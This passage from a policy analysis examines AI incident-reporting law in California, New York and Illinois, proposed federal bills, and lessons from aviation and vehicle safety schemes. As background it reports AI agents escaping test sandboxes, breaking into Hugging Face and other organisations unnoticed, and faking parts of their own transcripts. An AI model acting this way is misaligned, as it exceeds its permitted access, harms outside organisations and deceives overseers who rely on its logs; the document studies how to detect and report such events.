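Under the July version, California would have been much more likely to receive a report on the Hugging Face breach. The breach would probably have qualified as loss of control if the cost of repairing the company's systems counted as damage to property rights. The deception category would also have been easier to meet, because the July version lacked that category's hardest element.

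The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in September 2025 that the bill's supporters had accepted this and other changes "to address opposition concerns". Other changes dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. Companies would originally have had to publish their assessments of the risks from internal use, but the amended bill called for confidential summaries instead.

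SB 53's supporters had reason to compromise. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier, and several industry groups still opposed SB 53 or wanted more amendments. The risk of AI agents escaping was also easier to dismiss as speculative in 2025, because the best-known examples came from laboratory experiments. Supporters may have accepted a narrow law to avoid another veto.

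Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the July incident. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody can test the claim. But the requirement he gave up would have added little work for developers. A report under SB 53 only has to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. The high threshold might make sense if developers had to pay for a full investigation, but it is harder to defend for a form that may take an employee an hour.

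New York's law became narrower in a similar way. The version its legislature passed in 2025 covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. An earlier summary in National Law Review lists other examples, such as the escape of model weights and a critical failure of technical controls. Two of these examples describe the July breach well, though someone would still have had to show that the breach pointed to a danger of critical harm. New York then repealed this text and replaced it with one closer to California's. It also reduced the maximum fines, which were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones in the original bill, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

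Copying California made compliance simpler for companies and may have made the law easier to pass. It also meant three states adopted the same gap before any had seen how the definition worked. If New York had kept its own wording, the 2026 incidents would have shown which version produced more useful reports.

From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. Newsom's spokesperson defended the act to Mission Local as "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but widening the incident categories would need a new bill. That may now be politically easier, since OpenAI has publicly called for a stronger SB 53.

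### Other ways the state might learn of a near miss

California could still learn of an event outside the four categories from a large developer's quarterly summary of internal-use risks. If OpenAI assessed what the July breach implied about its internal models, the next summary should reflect that assessment. But because developers have to summarise their assessments rather than list individual failures, a company could describe the risk in general terms without mentioning a particular escape.

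SB 53 also limits how the state can share what it learns. Officials may send critical incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. This permission does not cover internal-use summaries, and the law restricts access to staff with a specific need to know. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, because these summaries are among the most likely to contain information that matters for national security. The restriction protects companies' secrets, but it could leave a serious warning with an office that has little power to act on it.

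Employees are another possible source of information. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the act or a substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident more broadly, to include property damage from stolen model weights. It uses that definition only to decide which employees it protects, so it does not expand what companies must report.

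Victims and other outsiders can also file reports through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Officials must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. In principle Hugging Face could have told the state about the attack on 16 July, but at that point it did not know whose agents were responsible. Without the developer's records, a victim may be able to add little.

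### What does general American law add?

Other American laws apply to some AI incidents but were written for other purposes. The SEC's four-day rule covers attacks on public companies' own systems and data. A publicly traded developer whose agents attacked someone else's systems might therefore have nothing to report. The rule did not apply to Hugging Face, the victim in July, because it was a private start-up.

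All 50 US states require companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, according to Reuters' *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026). These laws could cover a breach in which an agent copied medical records, but not one in which it took over a server containing only software. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal might not have triggered such a law if it had happened in the United States, because the agent is not known to have reached any personal records.

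The Federal Trade Commission's power over deceptive claims gives developers a reason to be accurate, but it does not create a deadline or a form for reporting incidents. Prosecutors could also use fraud or computer-crime laws if they could show that a company knowingly or recklessly allowed its system to commit a crime, but they would usually have to learn about the event first.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting the SEC's cybersecurity rules to AI. Public companies would report material AI incidents under a dedicated heading on Form 8-K. Their annual reports would include a permanent section on AI strategy, governance, risks and dependence on other companies' systems. The SEC would explain what counts as material and punish companies that exaggerate their use of AI. The proposal would also reverse changes made in 2012 that let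 large private firms avoid public reporting. This matters because several leading developers have grown very large without selling shares to the public.

The proposal would cover some events that state laws miss. A breach that injures nobody may still lead to official investigations and lost customers, and a reasonable investor would want to know about it. The proposal would also reach companies that use AI badly, not only those that build frontier models.

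Materiality is a poor test of whether a near miss should be disclosed. The richer a company is, the larger an accident has to be before it affects investors, so the biggest developers could lawfully withhold information about failures that would be material at a small one. Strauss and colleagues want disclosure to focus on material impacts rather than "abstract capabilities". That is a reasonable priority for investors, but evidence that a model can escape its test environment is valuable to a safety regulator even before the model has had any impact.

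### Federal promises and federal bills

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is not legally enforceable, so a company that broke its commitments would not be fined, though it would risk embarrassment and the administration's displeasure.

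Several bills would create legal duties. One is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. It would require anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. Unauthorised access to model weights, loss of control and deception of the developer would each count, even if nobody was hurt.

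The July breach would probably have been reportable under this bill as a loss of control, although defining that term would make this clearer. The bill is weaker on what happens after a report arrives. Like the state laws, it requires only a few basic facts in the report and leaves the rest to later regulations. It also gives the department no power to demand documents or testimony, so officials could learn of an escape within three days but then depend on the company to explain it. The bill would, however, let the Secretary of Commerce temporarily suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

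Anthropic has written its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early draft and one of several competing proposals. Developers that fall under it would have to check their models for serious dangers, make their safety plans public and tell the Department of Commerce about major incidents. Registered outside evaluators would review the developers regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Only the department could try to block a dangerous model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge.

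The duty on outside evaluators is the most interesting part because it would not depend on developers reporting themselves. But evaluators would report imminent risks, a narrower category than failures others could learn from. Anthropic would also be subject to the rules it is proposing, so it has useful knowledge of what is practical but also an interest in rules that suit its existing methods.

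#### Who should make the rules?

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both override at least some state rules on disclosure, outside review and incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say the laws it would displace include those in California, New York and Illinois. The White House has also tried to limit state AI laws through an executive order, which IAPP says relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding.

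The federal government's expertise is a good argument for a single federal rule. Arnold and Llerena think states will often lack the resources and political legitimacy to deal with AI risks to national security. Federal agencies can share intelligence, protect secrets and talk to allied governments. Representative Ro Khanna told Mission Local he did not regret opposing SB 1047, because he thinks regulation belongs at the federal level.

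The argument about compliance costs is weaker for incident reports than for AI regulation in general. The three states use the same definition and require the same four items in a report. IRMI sets out the requirements for New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* sets them out for Illinois. A developer could write one account within 72 hours and send it to all three states. Illinois's audits and New York's registration would add work, but they are separate from the duty to report incidents.

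Opponents of overriding state law fear that companies could escape state duties and face few federal ones instead. Congress might pass weak rules, or a court might strike down the federal reporting duties but leave the override in force. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act does not make the override depend on the federal duties remaining in force. An override that lapsed along with those duties would meet this objection without requiring states to run parallel systems indefinitely.

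SB 53 already offers a milder solution by letting California accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own incident rules if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose the federal standard and failed to follow it would break California law, so voluntary federal guidance could become binding on companies that opted in. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA defines incidents more broadly than the states do, but California would also have to be satisfied with its reporting terms.

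### The case against more paperwork

Business groups criticised SB 53 for nearly the opposite reasons to Arnold and Llerena. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations complained in a joint letter that a company could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error. They wanted at least 60 days to correct violations, and more flexibility in reporting incidents because companies may not know all the facts within 15 days.

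The last complaint is not persuasive. The first report can be a few sentences long, and SB 53 lets developers amend it when they learn more. The concern about fines is stronger, but the maximum fine is $1 million, and the amount must depend on the severity of the violation. The act also excuses false statements that a company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

The groups were more convincing when they argued that a small company the rules don't cover can build a dangerous model. They cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof that a modest firm can compete with much larger ones. Limits based on revenue or computing power will become less accurate as training becomes more efficient. Newsom made a related point when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that a focus on the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", and the same criticism applies to the law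 he later signed.

They also called quarterly summaries of internal risk unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal them. A state archive of the weaknesses in every leading developer's models would be a tempting target. The risk of theft is a reason to invest in security and leave technical details out of the summaries, but it would justify abandoning the summaries only if officials had no use for the information.

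The more serious doubt is whether officials can use the disclosed information. In SB 53, California's legislature found that voluntary reports were not consistent enough and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Yet according to the committee's analysis, the bill does not prescribe particular standards for the published disclosures. A system card counts as a transparency report if it includes the required items. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and tests, so a company could comply fully and still publish results that nobody can compare with a competitor's.

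It is also hard to tell whether companies are complying. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders can check that a framework exists, but not whether the company follows it. The audits that the legislature removed in 2025 would have helped. Illinois will require audits from 2028, so the same developers may soon have to demonstrate compliance there while only asserting it in California.

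From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report that aggregates the incidents it has reviewed and leaves out companies' names. Illinois plans something similar from 2028, according to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026). Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to omit many details to keep a company anonymous. The first Californian report could record no critical safety incidents for 2026 and still be accurate under the statute, even though AI agents broke into the systems of several organisations that year.

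## Which reports should be compulsory, and which voluntary and protected?

Several industries divide safety reports between two schemes. One legally requires companies to report the worst events, such as deaths and crashes. The other invites people to report mistakes and near misses, and promises not to punish them for doing so.

A plane crash is hard to hide, so a legal duty to report it mainly determines who reports, how soon and in what detail. But when a pilot misreads an altitude and lands safely, only the crew may know about the near miss, and the threat of punishment gives them a reason to keep quiet. Near misses are also far more common than harmful events, up to 300 times as common by one estimate that Wei and Heim cite.

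### Aviation's two schemes

American aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of an accident immediately. The NTSB investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines. Operators must also report a few listed near misses, such as when a crew had to obey a collision warning to avert a substantial risk of hitting another aircraft.

The voluntary scheme began with a near miss in October 1974, when a United Airlines crew misunderstood a clearance on the approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and almost hit a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board (NASA, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies*, 2026).

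The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, opened a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. On an early form, the FAA promised no disciplinary action over incidents reported within five days. After six months the programme had received no reports, according to the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that pilots would not trust a system in which their regulator received the reports. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run the programme, and it opened as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976.

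The first version's failure suggests that a promise of leniency is not enough if the people who make it can also punish. But besides changing who received the reports, NASA also involved unions and other aviation groups in the design, and their representatives then promoted the scheme to their members, according to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*.

Anyone can file an ASRS report. NASA stamps the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. Analysts then remove details that could identify the people involved, send warnings about urgent hazards to the FAA and others, and put selected reports in a public database. According to NASA, these analysts may not work for the FAA or an airline at the same time. The FAA has agreed not to seek the reports or use them to punish anyone, except for reports of accidents and crimes,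 which NASA passes on with the names attached. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

#### What the number of reports means

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the program's early days and about 8,800 a month in 2023 (106,087 for the year), according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, or roughly one alert for every 280 reports.

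Monthly reports rose more than twentyfold, but more people may have reported because they had heard of the scheme, trusted it more or found the form easier to use. NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of the events they describe, so the rise can't show how much the danger of flying changed.

A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. Charter airlines in one voluntary programme filed 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. The *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from ACSF, the charter industry's safety foundation, suggests that winter weather, safer operations or lower participation could each explain some of the decline.

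Researchers can sometimes estimate how many incidents go unreported by comparing independent sources. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that the FAA's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. At least ten other systems supplement the main one, so a controller may report an event that a pilot does not. Outsiders have no comparable set of sources for AI incidents, because the developer usually holds the only complete logs.

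### Medical devices and automated vehicles

In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received reports of fewer than 1% of medical device problems in hospitals. The more serious a problem was, the less likely the FDA was to hear of it. Manufacturers already had to report deaths and serious injuries, but they could not report failures they never heard about, and hospitals did not have to report until Congress required it in 1990.

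Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database are compulsory reports from device manufacturers. Many arrive late, however. In a 2025 *BMJ* study, Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined more than 4.4 million manufacturers' reports from 2019 to 2022. About 71% verifiably met the usual 30-day deadline, while about 9% arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event.

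Automated vehicles are a closer comparison with AI because the companies hold the data and the technology changes quickly. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or certain driver-assistance systems. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, such as fatal ones, and had to update the report after ten days.

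In the first figures, published in June 2022 and covering about ten months, carmakers reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, 273 of them in Teslas. These counts do not show which system was most dangerous, because NHTSA had not adjusted them for distance driven. Tesla also had many such cars on the road and received crash data from them automatically, while some rivals relied on customers to tell them about a crash. Compulsory counts can therefore have the same weakness as voluntary ones, since a company that monitors its products closely has more to report.

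A short reporting deadline did not guarantee an honest report. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car hit her. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine. Investigators could show that the reports were incomplete because the car had recorded video, which is a good reason to require AI developers to keep their logs.

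NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025. Companies now had five days to report the most serious crashes. They no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash if the only listed consequence was that a vehicle needed towing, and they could leave out minor automated-driving crashes that caused less than $1,000 of property damage. These changes reduced paperwork on events from which the agency probably learned little. They also made it hard to compare totals before and after the revision, so a regulator that expects to revise its thresholds should record which rule each report falls under.

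### Lessons from nine industries

In a study hosted by RAND, Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They chose American industries with well-established schemes, identified seven design choices from earlier research, and classified a selection of systems by those choices. The table applies their framework to ASRS.

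| Design choice | Main options | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning |
| Who reports and who receives | Companies, employees, users, victims, regulators and others | Mostly aviation workers, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety |
| How far the danger developed | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses |
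| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, then anonymous |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Alerts, research and a public database |

The most useful finding for AI is that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability well. People will admit less to an office that also imposes fines. Compulsory reports usually concern severe harm and go to a regulator, while agencies without regulatory powers tend to run the schemes meant for learning.

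A vague reporting threshold can weaken both compulsory and voluntary schemes. When NHTSA's demands for documents about defects were unclear, carmakers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled its vehicles for the problem it had disputed. Too many separate rules are also a problem. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies had at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. Reporting is simpler for spills and some transport accidents, because companies report to one centre run by the US Coast Guard, and its staff pass the report to the right agency.

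Compulsory reporting can also change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite research that found consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because companies took more care.

ASRS has been hard to copy. NASA runs a similar scheme for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. An AI scheme may have the same trouble, because AI developers compete fiercely and their workers have almost no unions, which help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes.

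Wei and Heim chose industries with established reporting systems, so their study can help someone design one but cannot show how much safer such systems make an industry. They did not compare costs with benefits, and they caution that lessons from the United States may not transfer elsewhere.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reaches a similar conclusion. It recommends compulsory reports for specified events, voluntary reports for others, and a channel for the public and journalists. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents. One authority would set minimum standards for all the channels, and other agencies could adapt those standards to their own fields.

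They argue for combining the channels because each has gaps. Voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. Public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on news coverage. In September 2023, the AI Incident Database held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents. A second large database classified harms differently, so researchers could not easily combine the two. Neither could include a failure that no journalist or member of the public had heard about.

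### Should AI near misses be compulsory?

Almost no one who supports AI incident reporting objects to compulsory reports of the most serious events. The Future Society, a non-profit, wants reporting to be compulsory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. It wants reporting of near misses and operational failures to be voluntary, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

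GovAI also wants compulsory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, and calls for a legal duty to report incidents that occur after deployment. A duty that began only at deployment could miss an escape from a test, and several of the 2026 incidents involved models under test.

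The small number of developers strengthens GovAI's case. NASA can learn about a common hazard even if most pilots who encounter it never report it, because thousands of others might. If one of five leading AI developers declines to report, information about a large part of the industry is missing. Victims cannot reliably supply it, since two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed the intrusion.

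Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a private agreement among developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous new capabilities. The companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, made the case for getting timely, usable warnings to the right people in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Without figures on how much the companies use the agreement, outsiders cannot tell whether it makes a compulsory scheme less necessary.

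Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would burden companies and produce information of little use. He prefers to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. He also warned that reports could lead to lawsuits, which would make such a policy hard to enact.

Whether compulsory reporting would be too burdensome depends mostly on how a reportable incident is defined. A duty to report each test run in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems would have required at most six short reports from Anthropic after its July review. A duty to report every run in which an agent tried something its instructions did not allow might require thousands, and officials could miss the important ones. OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations suggest that even a narrow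 rule would sometimes create substantial work, though the authorities would want to hear from a company with that many incidents.

One compromise would be to follow aviation, which makes reporting compulsory for a short list of near misses. Developers could have to report any event in which a model entered an outside system without permission or disabled the controls meant to contain it, even if no harm resulted. Lesser events, such as a failed attempt to get around a restriction, could go to a voluntary scheme. Officials could move a type of event from one list to the other once they had seen enough reports of it to know how useful they were.

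A duty to report near misses would also need a minimum standard of monitoring, or developers could avoid reporting by not looking for near misses. GovAI would also specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to identify whose agent was responsible for an event. The preserved data would help investigators reconstruct what happened, and better identification would help victims learn whom to ask.

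### Will reports lead to lawsuits?

The fear of lawsuits is reasonable, because plaintiffs can use a candid report. Wei and Heim cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in court. Companies that fear lawsuits can also write less down, which deprives both their own engineers and the courts of information.

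Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society argues that a good reporting system reduces this risk. A company in court has to show that it acted reasonably, and a record of reporting incidents, learning from other companies' reports and fixing problems would help it do so. Her argument is persuasive for a company that acts on what it learns. But a company that reported a weakness in March, left it in place and suffered a worse incident in May would have documented its own negligence. That risk gives the company an incentive to fix the weakness, which is useful for the public, but it may also lead the company's lawyers to oppose reporting it.

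### How a safe harbour works

A safe harbour spares a company or person some penalties in return for a report, which can make reporting cheaper than silence. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer 10 in fines, lawsuits and lost business. If it stays silent, it has a 20% chance of being found out, which would cost it 30. Silence costs 6 on average, so the developer says nothing. If the regulator waives a fine of 5 for companies that report, reporting costs 5, which is less than the average cost of silence.

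The regulator could instead increase what developers lose if they are caught hiding an incident. If that loss were 60, staying silent would lose the developer 12 on average, and it would report without any waiver. But this works badly when discovery is unlikely. With a 5% chance of discovery, the loss would have to exceed 200. A safe harbour is thus most useful for incidents that outsiders would probably never notice, such as many near misses.

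Aviation's version has strict limits. The FAA may still find that a pilot who reported to NASA broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she knew or should have known about it

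The FAA can still investigate a violation that a pilot has reported to NASA if it learns of the violation from another source. The pilot then produces the stamped receipt to have the penalty waived.

A separate FAA scheme covers companies. An older edition of the policy offers them a letter of correction instead of a fine if they disclose certain violations before the FAA finds out. According to AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58*, Southwest Airlines could not use this protection after missing required checks on its Boeing 737s, because whistleblowers inside the FAA had already raised the matter.

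The same condition would need careful wording for AI. When OpenAI identified its agents as the likely intruders at Hugging Face, the breach was already public but OpenAI's role was not. If a rule had withheld protection once the breach was known, OpenAI would have had no extra reason to come forward. Withholding protection only once the company's role was known would have rewarded the disclosure that outsiders most needed. The rule should reward reporting the earlier warning signs even more.

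#### What it should not cover

NASA's exclusions for crimes, deliberate violations and accidents are a sensible starting point. Kolt and colleagues propose protecting AI developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme, and sanctioning negligent or deliberate misreporting. Without such sanctions, a developer could file a vague or misleading report to get the protection.

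The law can protect a report without excusing the conduct it describes. A court could refuse to admit the report as evidence while still letting a victim obtain the underlying logs and question the engineers. A developer that had ignored earlier warnings would then remain liable for negligence. If the safe harbour also covered the conduct, the developer could take fewer precautions, report whatever went wrong and leave victims uncompensated.

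Aviation regulators can forgive inadvertent mistakes partly because pilots are themselves at risk in a crash and so have a strong reason to avoid one. An AI developer does not share the danger with the people its agents might harm. This is a reason to give companies less generous terms than pilots, and to make protection depend on fixing the problem.

A company can also pay a victim to stay silent. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used confidential settlements and broad court orders to keep product defects from the public. An AI developer whose agent attacked another organisation might compensate the victim in exchange for silence, then file a confidential report and receive protection. The public and other potential victims would not find out about the attack. A safe harbour could prevent this by requiring the company to notify victims first, and by excluding any company that restricts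 what victims may tell regulators or investigators.

Confidentiality will be harder to achieve in AI than in aviation. Airline and air taxi pilots sent NASA 4,695 reports in February 2026, so a report without a name is hard to trace. There are too few frontier AI developers for removing names to work as well, so restricting who can read the full report would probably protect a company better.

AI employees need a different kind of protection, because they may fear their employer more than the regulator. An engineer who sees agents escape from a test could report it through a confidential channel even if managers decided it was not worth reporting. The agency running the channel would need some independence to be trusted. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has no regulatory role, but it belongs to the Department of Commerce, which would enforce the reporting duties under two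 of the federal proposals. NASA, by contrast, is separate from both the FAA and the FAA's parent department.

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours before settling on one. The right amount of protection depends on how likely companies think discovery is, which outsiders don't know.

### Who should investigate?

Reports are of little use if nobody analyses them, as a recent aviation disaster showed. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters and planes came within 1,000 feet of each other near the airport 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times, according to Homendy's *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026).

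NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* explains that the FAA had the data but did not analyse them sufficiently or act in time. An NTSB investigator said that the FAA had mostly reviewed the encounters one at a time, checking whether someone had broken a rule, and had missed the pattern. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, she also said that staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because the reports made the facility look bad. Those pressures persisted inside the FAA despite fifty years of protected reporting to NASA.

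The NTSB could expose these failures because it does not answer to the FAA. It can demand evidence, and it lets companies and other parties with relevant knowledge take part in its investigations. Homendy's account also lists explanations that the evidence ruled out, including crew fatigue, mechanical faults and control tower understaffing. When a company reports on itself, readers can rarely be confident that it considered causes that would embarrass it.

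GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious AI incidents and near misses. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had to accept OpenAI's limits on their inquiry. An investigator with legal powers could have examined the company's safeguards and its response to the earlier alerts without asking permission.

Such an agency would need people who understand frontier models, most of whom work or have worked for developers. It would also have to move quickly. The NTSB took about a year to finish analyzing the collision, and in that time an AI developer might replace a model involved in an incident. But the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations 41 days after the crash, and the FAA removed the dangerous section of the helicopter route from its charts three days later. An AI investigator could likewise publish early warnings while the full inquiry continued.

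American law also offers a way to separate investigation from litigation. Courts cannot admit the NTSB's reports on an accident's cause as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but they can admit its investigators' factual findings. Victims can still sue, and investigators can discuss causes without deciding who should pay.

The NTSB cannot order the FAA to adopt its recommendations, but the Department of Transportation must respond to them in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any it rejects. GovAI would go further and require AI developers to plan how they will fix a failure, with someone checking that they carried out the plan.

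## What should standard incident and evaluation reports contain?

California, New York and Illinois require so little in an incident report that an official who reads one will know that something went wrong, but not why, or how another developer could avoid it. Two templates published in 2025 are much more detailed. The OECD's covers incident reports, and STREAM, written by a group of evaluation researchers, covers evaluation reports.

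### The OECD's incident form

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), Perset, Aranda and Rispal set out 29 fields that governments could use in voluntary or compulsory schemes. They began with 88 candidate fields from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's portal on product recalls. They kept ten that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 to fill gaps. A common form would help because existing incident databases record different information, and some lack the detail analysts need, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

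Asterisks mark the table's seven required fields. The last column gives an assessment of how well each group suits a model that its developer is still testing.

| Part of the form | Fields | Use for a model in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | Title\*; description\*; link between AI system and incident\*; who is reporting\*; supporting material\*; date of first known occurrence; country; system name and version; developer or deployer | Good, but date, version and developer are optional |
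| Harm | Severity\*; type of harm\*; amount of harm; unintended or wrongful use | Partial: "hazard" is a severity level, but harm type has no "none" |
| People and planet | Affected groups; effects on rights; related OECD principles | Low if nobody outside was affected |
| Economic setting | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment | Low: the narrowest deployment option is a pilot project |
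| Data | Link to training data | Useful, but hard to answer early |
| Model | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction of several AI systems | Mixed: usage rights rarely matter, interaction often does |
| Task | Task; maximum autonomy | Good |
| Other | Actions taken; steps to reproduce; anything else | Good |

The short list of required fields makes sense for a form that anyone can submit, because a member of the public may not know which model caused a problem. But a developer could complete every required field without giving a date or naming the model. Perset and colleagues allow each reporting scheme to require more fields, and a scheme for developers should require both of these.

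Near misses are hard to record in the harm field. A reporter can select "hazard" as the severity, the OECD's term for an event that could plausibly have led to harm, but must then choose a type of harm although none occurred. One person might choose the harm that could have followed and another might choose "other". Separate fields for actual and possible harm would solve this.

The field linking the AI system to the incident is harder to fix. Its options are direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance or misuse, human error, breach of a legal framework, and "other". Anthropic's accidentally open internet connection fits "human error", which includes faulty configuration. But the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents doesn't fit "direct cause", which the OECD defines as a malfunction or an erroneous output, because the agents were skillfully doing something nobody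 had asked them to do.

Perset and colleagues acknowledge that governments may need extra guidelines to learn about causes and remedies from people with privileged access. Frontier developers have that access, so they should have to answer more questions in their reports than members of the public do.

### What the 2026 incidents add

The report form should include several questions that Arnold and Llerena asked after the Hugging Face breach, some of which the AI researcher Stephen Casper had asked first. They cover the strength of the sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain the agents), the agents' instructions and incentives, and how their safeguards differed from those on public models. The sandbox's strength matters because an escape from a weak one mainly calls for better engineering, while an escape from a strong one is better evidence of the model's abilities.

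Developers should report the facts about a model's incentives separately from their interpretation of why it acted as it did. Outside investigators corrected OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face breach. Readers could have questioned that explanation if OpenAI had published the scoring rule and the agents' instructions in July.

A developer should also list each safeguard on the public version of the model and state whether it was on, weakened or off. Readers could then judge whether customers might encounter the same behaviour.

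A single "time to detection" field is not enough, because an alarm may sound within minutes but staff may take weeks to recognise what it means. The form should record separate times for the first known event, the first alert, when staff understood the alert, containment, and notice to those affected. Arnold and Llerena would also ask how much effort it took to regain control and whether any harm was continuing.

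Developers asked about earlier similar events should have to describe how they searched for them. Anthropic would truthfully have answered "none known" until it examined its records in July. An answer that gives the number of test runs searched and the period they cover is much more informative. Kolt and colleagues would also have developers report cases where internal procedures failed or staff did not follow them, which would include a wrongly dismissed alert.

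### Keeping records and tracing agents

A report is hard to check if the evidence behind it is gone, so GovAI wants rules on preserving data. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, an early-stage proposal published to invite criticism, makes preservation the first task. In the first six hours, a response team would secure the logs and record the model and evaluation versions before anyone settled on an explanation.

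The Hugging Face investigation suggests that developers also need logs that agents cannot edit, such as network records held on a separate system, because agents had faked parts of some transcripts. The investigators could not run the main model involved, so developers should keep a working copy of each model that took part. They should also keep staff messages and records of decisions, because model transcripts cannot show why a person let a test continue.

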